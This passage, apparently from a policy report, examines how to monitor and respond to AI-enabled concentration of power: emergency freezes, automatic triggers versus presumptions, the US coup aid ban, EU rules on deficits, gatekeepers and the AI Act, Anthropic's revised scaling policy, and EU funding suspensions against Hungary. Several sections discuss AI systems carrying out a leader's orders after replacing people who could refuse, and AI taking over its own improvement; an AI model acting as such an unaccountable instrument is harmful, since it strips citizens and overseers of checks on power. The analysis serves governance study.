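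The technology industry can be just as selective. Techdirt notes that venture capitalists who attacked the Biden administration's mild AI policies as a threat to the industry have not complained about Trump's demands for equity. The article is a polemic, and some investors may be silent because they fear retaliation. But if they object only to rules from administrations they dislike, fear of government power does not explain their position.

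Companies may still have good reason to resist. Stead and Hobbs call Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War "a warning shot" for the risks of extreme power concentration. A company worried about an abusive president can refuse to hand over its best model and, without contradiction, accept independent auditors, court orders and questions from a cross-party committee. If it rejects those too, it is using the danger of government abuse to avoid all oversight.

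Established companies can also gain by encouraging alarm. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that talk of catastrophe can support strict licensing, computing thresholds and costly compliance procedures, which may keep out smaller developers and open-source competitors. The effect depends on how the rules are designed. The American state laws, for example, reduce this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for large developers.

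### Safeguards

The best protection is to choose a response that gives the responder as little new power as possible.

| Warning | A response that gathers power | A response that spreads power |
|---|---|---|
| One executive can remove a model's safeguards | A ministry takes over the company's permissions | Removal requires approval from two officers and an outside auditor |
| One official approves all of a ministry's contracts | The president's office takes over the approvals | Parliament restores the rule of three signatures |
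| One company has a model far ahead of all others | The government buys a controlling stake | Several independent institutions get supervised access |

Spreading access to a model is riskier than spreading authority over it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that wide access also raises the question of whether anyone can monitor and govern powerful capabilities, so neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe. Requiring several people to approve a model's most dangerous uses would spread power without creating another copy of the model.

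Forceful measures should also require approval from a body that gains nothing from them. That rules out both the ministry that would run a seized company and a panel of the company's competitors. Peltz's findings support using courts and legislators, since abuse of emergency powers was less likely in countries with an independent high court and opposition parties able to investigate the government.

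An approval rule can also fail. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. The requirement may give leaders another rule to break, or leaders who expect the chamber to say no may go ahead without asking. Approval therefore helps only if the people carrying out the order refuse to act without it. If AI systems carry out the order, their designers would have to build in that refusal. Bjørnskov and colleagues also found that, among 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, unlawful ones were more common where constitutions listed more grounds for an emergency. This is weak evidence for listing a few specific conditions rather than many dangers.

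Expiry dates prevent a temporary measure from continuing by default, but Hungary's successive emergencies show why renewal should be difficult. Each renewal could require new evidence and a larger majority. An expiry date also cannot undo some actions, such as officials copying a company's model during a 60-day restriction, so the order should forbid copying from the start. Peltz finds that the design of emergency provisions affects the risk of abuse, but this does not show how much expiry dates reduce that risk.

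Publishing the reasons for a response makes it easier to notice when the response does not fit the danger. The responder should identify the dashboard reading that prompted the measure, explain what the measure is supposed to prevent and say why a milder one would not work. If the stated problem is one executive's access to a model, for example, dismissing the whole board needs further explanation. Some details will have to stay secret, but a cross-party committee can see them.

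Reviewers should later compare who could command the AI systems before and after a measure taken in response to a warning, and should be able to reverse any change in command that the measure did not require. The reviewers would need protection too, so nobody who gains from a measure should be able to change the rules for reviewing it. During its emergency in the 1970s, India amended its constitution to limit judicial review of emergency declarations, although it later reversed the change.

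### Could safeguards make a response too slow?

Yoon's attempt to impose martial law in South Korea was over in one night, and AI could make a seizure of power even faster. A committee that deliberates for two weeks might act too late. A leader planning a coup might also use the safeguards to delay a response, for example by having allies on the committee ask for more evidence.

In the earlier example, the restriction with safeguards did 80 units of harm, including the remaining risk of abuse, and would prevent a loss of 300 units if it came immediately. At a 39% probability of danger, it is worth imposing as long as it still prevents a loss of about 204 units, so it could lose about a third of its benefit to delay from the safeguards and still be worthwhile. A two-day hearing would probably reduce the benefit by far less than that in a crisis that lasts months, but could eliminate it in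 a crisis that lasts one night.

For the fastest cases, the law could allow an immediate freeze of perhaps 72 hours, with approval needed only to extend it. During the freeze, nobody, including the responder, could copy the model, change its instructions or remove its safeguards. Existing uses would continue, so hospitals and cyber defences would keep the services they need. Acting before a hearing is reasonable because the responder would gain little that lasts beyond the freeze. The freeze could still help a competitor, or protect someone who had already gained control, so the hearing should take place within those 72 hours.

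A freeze is much harder to enforce against a head of state. A court can order the president's office to stop changing the army's AI systems, but someone has to be able to cut off the office's access to those systems if it disobeys. That person needs this authority before the warning, because once AI systems have replaced everyone who could refuse the president, the president can ignore the order however quickly the court issues it.

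## Automatic triggers, presumptions and judgement

When a reading crosses a threshold, someone has to decide how to respond, unless the people who set the threshold have already decided. An automatic trigger is a rule that makes a response follow without a further decision. At the other extreme, the host of the monitor only gives advice, which officials can ignore.

### From automatic to advisory

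Suppose an auditor finds that one executive at an AI company can remove the safeguards from its best internal model without anyone else's approval. The law could treat that finding in at least five ways, listed here from most to least binding.

| Option | What happens next | How someone could prevent a response |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic response | The company must withdraw the executive's access within three days | Change the law or dispute the finding |
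| Rebuttable presumption | The regulator orders the withdrawal unless the company shows that the access is safe | Produce convincing evidence |
| Duty to act or explain | The regulator orders the withdrawal or publishes its reasons for not doing so | Publish a reason |
| Duty to deliberate | A parliamentary committee must hold a hearing and vote within a month | Win the vote |
| Advice | The host publishes the finding and a recommendation | Do nothing |

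An automatic response or a presumption removes the executive's access unless somebody intervenes, while a duty to deliberate or mere advice leaves that access in place unless somebody acts. This default matters most when the people in charge are divided, busy or afraid.

Even an automatic response requires one judgement, because someone has to decide whether the condition holds. The auditor might have to decide, for example, whether a deputy who signs whatever the executive asks for counts as a second approver. If the response is burdensome, people who want to avoid it have a strong reason to contest a finding that the condition holds, or to prevent one.

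### The case for binding rules

Binding rules save time. A committee that postpones its decision three times, by two weeks each time, gives the executive six more weeks of sole control. Even an honest committee can do this, because there is nearly always more evidence to wait for.

Automatic triggers also protect officials from blame. When only one warning in 13 is right, an official who orders an audit will usually find nothing and have to explain the expense, while one who does nothing will usually face no consequences. If the law requires the audit, the official no longer has to take a personal risk to order it.

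The best argument for binding rules is that powerful actors can pressure whoever exercises judgement. Legislators can agree on a rule before they know whom it will affect, but anyone exercising judgement later knows which president or company the decision involves. In most fields this pressure stays roughly constant as a danger grows, but with power concentration it increases. Discretion is therefore least reliable when an actor really is escaping control, because that actor has more and more to offer or threaten.

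### The case for judgement

Judgement is useful when the indicator is a poor measure of the danger. Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed criteria for good "tripwires" in AI, including a link to a plausible threat, meaning that a model with the capability in question would pose a risk if its developer deployed it widely without safeguards. That criterion is sensible for weapons or hacking, but it would be misleading for exclusive access, because the danger there comes from a model that only a few people can use.

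A rule's drafters also can't foresee every circumstance. A rule that forced developers to release every model after 90 days of internal use might have seemed reasonable until Anthropic built a model that could break into major operating systems. Rules can have perverse results too. Under the same rule, a company could release a weakened version of a model on day 89 and keep the original for itself.

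In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn, for similar reasons, against treating indicators of AI progress as "trip wires" that would automatically set off strategic responses. Their indicators include the share of AI research that AI systems carry out. They advise caution because AI has already passed professional examinations, beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years and won users very quickly, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people disagree about what crossing one means, and the right response depends on context. They still consider the indicators valuable for structuring assessment and giving people a shared vocabulary.

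This history is weaker evidence against automatic triggers than it first appears. No law specified what should happen when an AI passed a bar exam, so the lack of response shows what happens when a threshold has no consequences attached. One could equally cite it as a reason to attach them. A better objection is that thresholds are hard to specify, which is at least as true for power as for capabilities.

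Sarma and colleagues still recommend some concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or when AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. If one of these triggers were met, planners would have to reconsider their assumptions, but they would still decide for themselves what to conclude.

Others would fix the threshold and keep the response mild. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, as IFP reports. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports preparing to do so by specifying when such research is likely to pose severe risks. If research crossed that threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that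 makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Because companies could decline the incentives, a mistaken threshold would do less harm than under a ban. However, a company determined to gain power would probably decline them.

### The US ban on aid after coups

Since 1986, annual US spending laws have barred most direct aid to the government of any country whose "duly elected" leader the military overthrows. This response to a seizure of power looks automatic. According to *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (Arieff, Lawson and Chesser, 2021), the president could not waive the ban, and aid could resume only after the secretary of state certified that a democratically elected government had taken office. But the law set no deadline for deciding whether a coup had happened.

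In July 2013 Egypt's army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, and suspended the constitution. Egypt was an important US ally and was receiving about $1.5 billion a year from the United States. Three and a half weeks later, State Department spokeswoman Jen Psaki said that "the law does not require us to make a formal determination" about whether a coup had taken place. *If You Think You Had a Bad Day on Friday* (Wittes, 2013) reproduces her exchange with reporters, in which she also said, "We have determined we're not going to make a determination," and acknowledged that calling the event a coup would be "a certain trigger."

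The administration thus avoided the automatic response by declining to make the finding that would have triggered it. Some senators tried to require the government to withhold the restricted aid from Egypt, but the Senate set their proposal aside by 86 votes to 13 (Congressional Record, 2013).

The rule still had some influence. Later that year, the administration withheld most military aid, and officials told congressional staff that they had quietly decided to respect the law, although they still refused to call the event a coup (Arab News). Starting with the 2014 budget, Congress made funds for Egypt available despite other laws, subject to conditions.

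Elsewhere the ban often worked as written. Arieff and colleagues list Fiji, Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau, Mali and Thailand among the countries that lost aid until they held elections. In 2009, the State Department said there had been a coup in Honduras, but did not call it a "military" one. In 2010, it argued that Niger's president was no longer "duly elected" because he had outstayed his term. In both cases it suspended aid anyway as a matter of policy, which left it free to restart some aid before elections. Officials who wanted to could therefore use their discretion to reach nearly the same result as the rule.

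A critic at the Council on Foreign Relations attacked the evasion in Egypt and the law's rigidity. In Mali, the ban had prevented the United States from helping a government that was fighting al-Qaeda. The critic argued that the administration should have followed the law and immediately asked Congress for the power to waive it, a power Congress had granted for Pakistan in 2001. A waiver would have formally weakened the ban, but it would have required someone to take public responsibility for an exception.

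### European deficits and bank capital

The European Union's deficit rules had a clear numerical threshold but relied on politicians to enforce it. Governments agreed to keep their budget deficits at or below 3% of GDP except in unusual circumstances. A euro country that exceeded the limit and failed to correct course could eventually be fined up to 0.5% of GDP. Germany had pressed for the rules in the 1990s, but by 2003 both Germany and France were over the limit.

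In November 2003 the European Commission recommended that finance ministers declare France's and Germany's efforts to cut their deficits inadequate and order them to do more. Too few ministers agreed, and they suspended the procedures. France and Germany could not vote on their own cases, but each could vote on the other's. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2004, but ruled that the ministers' failure to adopt the recommendations was not a decision it could annul. A 2005 reform gave governments more allowances.

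The ministers had a reasonable economic argument, since deep cuts in a weak economy can make a recession worse. Romano Prodi, the Commission's president, had called the rules "stupid" in 2002 because they were rigid. But the two governments that escaped had the largest economies in the euro area, so it is hard to tell whether the ministers used good judgement or deferred to power.

In 2011 the EU changed its rules so that the Commission's proposals for sanctions on euro countries would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against them. This made it harder for ministers to let a case drop, but it also moved the political pressure to the Commission, and a stricter voting rule does little if the body that proposes sanctions is afraid to do so. In 2016 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said France had received leeway "because it is France." When Spain and Portugal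 missed their targets that year, the Commission proposed fines of zero.

Banks build up a buffer of extra capital when credit grows fast, and regulators set its size under a duty to act or explain. They calculate a recommended rate with the Basel formula, then use their own judgement to choose the actual rate. EU law requires them to publish both rates and justify their choice, so outsiders can see whenever a regulator departs from the formula.

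Regulators can be wise to depart from the formula. After a large credit boom, the long-run trend stays high for years, so the formula can produce a buffer of zero even when banks are taking new risks. It did so in Britain throughout the late 2010s. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee nevertheless raised the buffer to 1% from November 2018, so it could release it when the pandemic struck in March 2020, while most other European regulators had little to release.

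The duty to explain probably works better for bank capital than it would for power concentration. Members of the British committee were largely insulated from elections and did not set rules for their own employer. A regulator deciding whether to restrict the president's AI systems would be in a much weaker position, and might publish a poor explanation to hide that it had decided out of fear.

### Two presumptions in technology law

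A presumption puts the burden of proof on the company. American merger law uses one when a merger would greatly increase market concentration, and two European laws apply the same approach to technology companies.

The Digital Markets Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets tests of size and reach:

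- It had at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and it offers the same core service in at least three member states.
- That service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

The company must notify the Commission within two months of meeting the thresholds. It can argue that, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper despite its size, and the Commission can investigate if the evidence seriously challenges the presumption. After a fuller investigation, the Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds as a gatekeeper.

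Both exceptions have proved useful. In September 2023 the Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft for 22 services, but accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not gateways despite their size. In February 2024, after investigations, it decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing and Edge. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued that its market value came mainly from China, but the EU's General Court rejected its challenge in July 2024. The Commission used the other exception in April 2024, when it designated Apple's iPad operating system, which had too few users to meet the thresholds.

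By 2025 the EU's Digital Markets Act had led to penalties, including fines of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. That November the Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which a purely automatic rule would have excluded because they had not met the thresholds. This kind of judgement matters for power concentration because cloud companies could cut off AI developers that depend on them.

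The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act classifies models with these capabilities as having systemic risk and imposes stricter duties on their developers. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that, exceptionally, the model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold and change the threshold without going through the full legislative process.

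A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as 6 × the number of parameters the model uses at a time × the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

about a third of the threshold, though the model competed with some of the best then available. The presumption also became less selective as computing got cheaper. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵. The later American state laws use 10²⁶.

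The Act scheduled the Commission's power to fine these models' developers to start in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how well the presumption works once developers can be fined. The Digital Markets Act has a longer record, which shows that companies can rebut a presumption without making it meaningless.

Both laws base their presumptions on size because it is easy to measure. A chief executive could take sole control of a model without triggering either presumption. A presumption about power could instead apply when someone takes such control. This would be more practical than waiting for proof, because the company already knows who can command its models, while the regulator has to find out. If the company refused to produce its access records, it would fail to rebut the presumption, so it would no longer benefit from secrecy.

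### Anthropic withdraws its own trigger

A company can weaken a trigger it sets for itself, as Anthropic did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, linked dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. If a model reached a capability level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause its development and deployment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a "binary trigger." On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that drops the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do.

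Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide some safeguards for future models, such as protection against the most capable state hackers.

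Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged the company, because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but it had the same incentive as the State Department did over Egypt.

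He also reports that a less demanding trigger worked. The old policy required strong protection against people who trick a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved that protection without something like the policy, because many teams had to cooperate and a public commitment made the goal hard to ignore. The company could meet this requirement with reasonable effort, whereas he saw no way to meet the higher ones in time without pausing, perhaps for years.

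Critics doubt that the original promise was a real one. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. The commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied to similar complaints that he had seen few specifics about who promised what. He added that such policies had always allowed exceptions if competitors did not follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he had never trusted the policy, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

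Chris Painter of METR called the change understandable but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which risk grows in small steps and no single step leads anyone to stop (Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*). Engadget's headline links the timing to a Pentagon pressure campaign, but that is weak evidence that the pressure caused the change, since Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year.

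Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also observe that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But they had doubted that it would ever pause, and prefer honesty about this to a promise it would not keep. They also welcome the regular risk reports that the new policy introduced, particularly because these can cover internal models.

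Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has a significant lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if its competitors have strong safeguards that it does not yet match. The condition about a lead matters for power concentration because a company far ahead of everyone else also has exclusive access. But Anthropic decides whether it is in the lead, and it can revise the policy again. It had issued three further versions by the end of May 2026.

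Anthropic has since slowed down without a trigger. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Discretion can produce real caution, but it also lets the company decide how long the delay lasts. The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so this was an easier test than a pause that threatened its survival would be.

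### Making someone decide

The Egypt and Anthropic cases both suggest that designers should make the finding mandatory before they make the response mandatory. A law could require a named body to state within 30 days whether the condition holds, and to publish its evidence. Arieff and colleagues similarly ask whether Congress should require a determination under the coup rule within a specified time. The body making the finding should not stand to lose from it, as Anthropic did, or run the policy that it would disrupt, as the State Department did.

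If the evidence is still ambiguous at the deadline, the reviewing body may have to report that it cannot tell, and the law should say in advance what happens then. If the question is one of checkable fact, such as who can remove safeguards, the presumption against the company could stay in force, because the company could clear up the doubt by opening its records. If the question is a contested judgement, such as whether a model is dangerously good at political strategy, the uncertainty may be nobody's fault, and it would be fairer to order more testing.

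How binding the response should be then depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do. An order to preserve access logs and admit auditors could be automatic, since the cost–loss rule justifies it even when most warnings are false. A presumption, with a quick hearing, could be enough to withdraw one executive's sole access. Suspending a company's work should require deliberation. Each rule also needs a public, temporary emergency exception that can be challenged, because officials without a lawful exception may pretend that the triggering condition never occurred.

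### Standing limits instead of alarms

Some limits on power apply whether or not anyone has raised an alarm. Examples include presidential term limits, a rule that two people must approve the removal of a model's safeguards, and the minimum human participation that Moon and Boudreaux propose. Supporters consider such limits better than any alarm because they do not depend on someone noticing the danger in time. They also avoid the political difficulty of accusing a particular person, since they apply to everyone from the start.

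Suppose an organisation has a 1% chance each year of a seizure of power that would do 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10 units a year. An alarm catches 80% of real dangers, but the response comes in time in only half of those cases, so it prevents 4 units a year. The alarm also sounds in about 10.7% of years, mostly when there is no danger, and each response does 10 units of harm, or 1.07 a year on average. The alarm's net benefit is therefore 2.93 units a year. A standing limit that stops 60% of attempts prevents 6 units a year, so it is better than the alarm if the limit itself does less than about 3.07 units of harm a year.

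These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Limits that impose little burden, such as a second signature, should apply permanently. More burdensome limits, such as the legal waiting period that Amodei proposes, are harder to justify in years when nothing is wrong.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents such speed limits as a way to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but insufficient. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. A standing limit in one country can also shift power to actors elsewhere that it does not bind.

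Another weakness of standing limits is that people at the top often exempt themselves. The American military requires at least two people to carry out a nuclear launch, but the president alone can order one. Anthropic recommends that companies whose AI can automate research have controls that even the chief executive cannot get around. This is one of the most relevant safeguards in any company's policy, but it is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow on its own.

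Leaders can also abolish limits, as Erdoğan did when Turkey moved to a presidential system, or break them in secret. For example, an executive might keep a private copy of a model that the approval rule does not cover. Someone still has to monitor the limits, but this is easier than monitoring power concentration in general. If every removal needs two signatures, an auditor only has to look for removals with fewer than two.

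Other indicators would still be needed for dangers that no existing limit covers. A requirement for two signatures does not stop a company from gaining control of a ministry through lawful contracts, or a president from replacing officials with obedient AI before parliament has thought to forbid it. When a monitor finds a new route like this, legislators can add a limit that blocks later attempts without waiting for a warning.

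## How the EU and regional bodies have acted on warnings about democracy

Several regional organisations already monitor their member governments for signs that a leader is escaping control. They mostly rely on conditionality, which makes funding or membership rights depend on meeting stated standards. Their record is some of the best available evidence on whether warnings about power lead to useful responses. The European Union's dispute with Hungary is especially informative because the EU warned the government for years, suspended its funding, and released the remaining funds after voters chose a new government.

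### The EU's three instruments

The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, has published a Rule of Law Report every year since 2020. It covers corruption, the courts, the media and other checks on government in each member state, and since 2022 it has included recommendations. Governments face no penalty for ignoring them, but the Commission can use the findings as evidence in other procedures.

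Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union can cost a country its vote in the Council, where national ministers make EU law. The procedure has several stages:

1. The Commission, the European Parliament or a third of the member states proposes that the Council recognise a clear risk of a serious breach of EU values.
2. The Council hears the government concerned and may send it recommendations. It can then confirm the risk if Parliament consents and four-fifths of the other member states agree, which means at least 21 of 26.
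3. To go further, the leaders of all the other member states must agree that a serious and persistent breach exists.
4. Ministers can then suspend the country's voting rights by a large majority.

One friendly government can block the third stage of the Article 7 procedure. Genovese (2026), in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*, reports that EU institutions have started the procedure only twice, against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, and that neither case reached sanctions. For several years, the two countries' governments were allies and could protect each other.

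The Conditionality Regulation, which has applied since January 2021, avoids this veto because it lets the Council suspend EU money by a qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. But the regulation (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2092*, 2020) covers only breaches of the rule of law that affect the EU's budget or financial interests, or seriously risk doing so, "in a sufficiently direct way". It would easily cover rigged contracts for an EU-funded road, but probably not a refusal to renew the licence of a radio station critical of the government, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2026 that Hungary had violated freedom of expression by doing this.

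The Commission must first notify the government, which has one to three months to reply. The Commission then has about a month to assess the reply, the government has another month to comment on the planned penalty, and the Commission has a month to make its proposal. The Council has one month to decide, or three in exceptional circumstances. The process takes roughly five to nine months if everyone uses the time allowed. A government that considers its treatment seriously unfair can ask for a discussion among national leaders, which pauses the decision.

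### Hungary from the first warnings to the release

Viktor Orbán returned to office in 2010 with enough seats to rewrite Hungary's constitution without the opposition. The European Parliament adopted a report criticising the results in 2013 and started the Article 7 procedure in 2018. Ministers from other countries then questioned Hungarian representatives many times, but the Council never sent Hungary a recommendation, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group. In a later resolution, *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary*, the European Parliament said the situation had worsened considerably since the procedure began and criticised the Commission and the Council for not acting decisively.

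The Commission did not use the Conditionality Regulation for its first 15 months because it was waiting for the court to reject a challenge from Hungary and Poland. It notified Hungary under the regulation in April 2022, a few weeks after Orbán won another election. Its main complaint was about public procurement, including irregular contracts and officials' conflicts of interest.

In December 2022 the Council suspended €6.3 billion in EU funding for Hungary, according to Telex's *Hungary starts year with loss of more than €1 billion* (2026). The Commission had wanted to suspend 65% of the money in three programmes, but the Council reduced this to 55% because Hungary had made some progress. Only Hungary and Poland voted against the suspension, whereas under Article 7 Poland's vote alone could have prevented sanctions.

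To get the money back, Hungary had to meet 17 conditions that its own government had proposed. They included setting up an anti-corruption body called the Integrity Authority and reducing the share of public contracts that attracted only one bid. The Council also barred new EU funding for the politically connected foundations that ran many Hungarian universities.

Under the regulation, suspended commitments expire unless the EU restores them within two years after the year they belong to. Hungary therefore permanently lost €1.04 billion at the end of 2024 and €1.08 billion at the end of 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the first loss was the first time the EU had enforced such a measure. The losses were painful but too small to bring down a government, each equal to about half a percent of Hungary's annual economic output.

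Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election of 12 April 2026 with 141 of 199 seats. Turnout was 79%, the highest since Hungary's transition to democracy in 1990, according to Wahl's *Hungary* (2026). Magyar took office on 9 May. His government joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget, and gave the Integrity Authority more power. The government said it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026).

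Hungary notified the Commission of its reforms on 9 September. The Commission proposed lifting the measures two weeks later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress* (2026), and the Council agreed on 13 October. The Council released €4.2 billion, which was all that remained of the original €6.3 billion. Another year's share would have expired at the end of December.

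### What the money achieved and what the voters did

Orbán's government did make some changes to get EU money. By spring 2023, EU sources had told Telex that Hungary had met many of the conditions. That year it also passed a judicial reform to unlock funds the EU was withholding under separate rules on fundamental rights. Liberties (2026), a network of civil liberties organisations, considers the withheld funds a source of real economic and political leverage. It nevertheless classified Hungary as a "dismantler" of the rule of law for 2025.

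On 12 December 2023, Hungary's parliament created a Sovereignty Protection Office with broad powers to investigate people and organisations suspected of serving foreign interests. The next day, the European Commission decided that Hungary's judicial reform was good enough to release €10.2 billion in EU funds. A government can meet a set of conditions about courts while building a new instrument of control that the conditions do not cover. A monitor of AI power concentration could have the same problem if a company met every condition on access to one model but gave its chief executive sole control of the next.

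Talks on the remaining conditions stalled in early 2024. János Bóka, the minister responsible, said the government now saw them as a political problem rather than a legal and technical one. In the Commission's judgement, the new government met the conditions four months after taking office. The main obstacle had therefore been the old government's unwillingness to meet them, which more than three years of suspension had not overcome.

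The suspension might still have helped to change the government. Tisza campaigned on a promise to bring home EU funds, which Magyar valued at 8 trillion forints. But voters were also judging 16 years of rule by one party and a long record of corruption allegations, and we can't know how they would have voted without the suspension. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the EU removed Orbán. It does support the conclusion that the suspension gave the opposition a popular promise and gave the next government a deadline and a list of reforms.

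The suspension could also have backfired. *Orban's defeat opens the door to EU funds* (2026), from the Brussels research institute CEPS, points out that Orbán's government still controlled the money the EU hadn't suspended. Evidence suggests it used that control to discriminate against recipients outside its political camp, notably the city of Budapest. The restrictions on universities hurt students and researchers, and the EU's poor explanation of these restrictions reduced public support for them.

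The EU's rules required governments to keep paying the final recipients of suspended funds. This protected few recipients in Hungary, because the programmes had not started and nobody was yet entitled to payment. CEPS also thinks such protection should be limited, because a suspension that hurts nobody puts no pressure on the government.

### Was the money a political weapon?

When the first billion euros of EU funds for Hungary expired, Bóka, speaking for Orbán's government, accused the EU of withholding money because of its "political agenda", as quoted in The European Conservative's *Hungary Hits Back at Brussels for 'Permanently' Blocking €1 Billion EU Funds*. Critics also accused the EU of applying double standards after the election, because Tisza belongs to the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the European Parliament. Within weeks of Orbán's defeat, the EPP's leader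 suggested ending the Article 7 procedure, according to The European Conservative's *Brussels' Double Standards Exposed as It Prepares To Drop Hungary Case*.

The Commission replies that the funds depend on specific benchmarks and financial rules, not on any general judgement about democracy, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks*. This is a good answer to Bóka, because Hungary had proposed the conditions itself, nearly every other government had voted for the suspension, and in late 2024 Hungary admitted that it had not met all the requirements on the university foundations.

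The reply is weaker for decisions to release money, where some of the suspicion comes from Orbán's opponents. The Commission released the €10.2 billion one day before a summit at which Orbán could veto decisions on Ukraine. His government had already indicated that it would link those decisions to its EU money, according to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023). Members of the European Parliament suspected that the Commission was paying him to drop his veto, Euronews (2026) reports, and Parliament sued.

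In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice, recommended in a non-binding opinion that the release of funds to Hungary be annulled. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had allowed payment before the required reforms were in force or being applied, and had not explained why it departed from its own requirements. She thought it owed that explanation to EU citizens as well as to Hungary. However, she found that Parliament had not sufficiently supported its claim that the Commission had misused its powers.

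Parliament had brought the case almost two years before the opinion, in which Ćapeta criticized the Commission for being too lenient with Orbán. Some, including The European Conservative in *EU Court Says Hungary Funds Were Unlawfully Released in 2023*, nonetheless presented the opinion as pressure on him because it came two months before the election.

The October 2026 release was also fast, taking 34 days from Hungary's notification, compared with about eight months to impose the suspension. Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, went to Budapest with two colleagues and found that the reforms largely met the Commission's conditions. But in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* (2026), he said he would have preferred the Commission to wait until the reforms were working in practice. The European Public Prosecutor's Office, for example, will probably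 not start investigations in Hungary before mid-2027.

The EU had faced the same choice in Poland, where it released up to €137 billion soon after a change of government in 2023. Wahl cites two law professors, John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, who think the Commission acted too quickly there. Acting quickly has some merit, though, because a new government that passes difficult reforms and gets nothing for them may lose the next election. In Hungary's case, more money was also about to expire.

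Party loyalty probably affected how the EU treated Hungary, but for a long time it helped Orbán. His party, Fidesz, belonged to the European People's Party (EPP) until 2021. In *The European Union's Authoritarian Equilibrium* (2020), R. Daniel Kelemen argues that this partisan protection and EU money helped Orbán's government survive. Closing the Article 7 case requires a two-thirds majority in Parliament, so the EPP cannot do it without support from other groups. A similar rule could stop a monitor's political allies from cancelling a warning.

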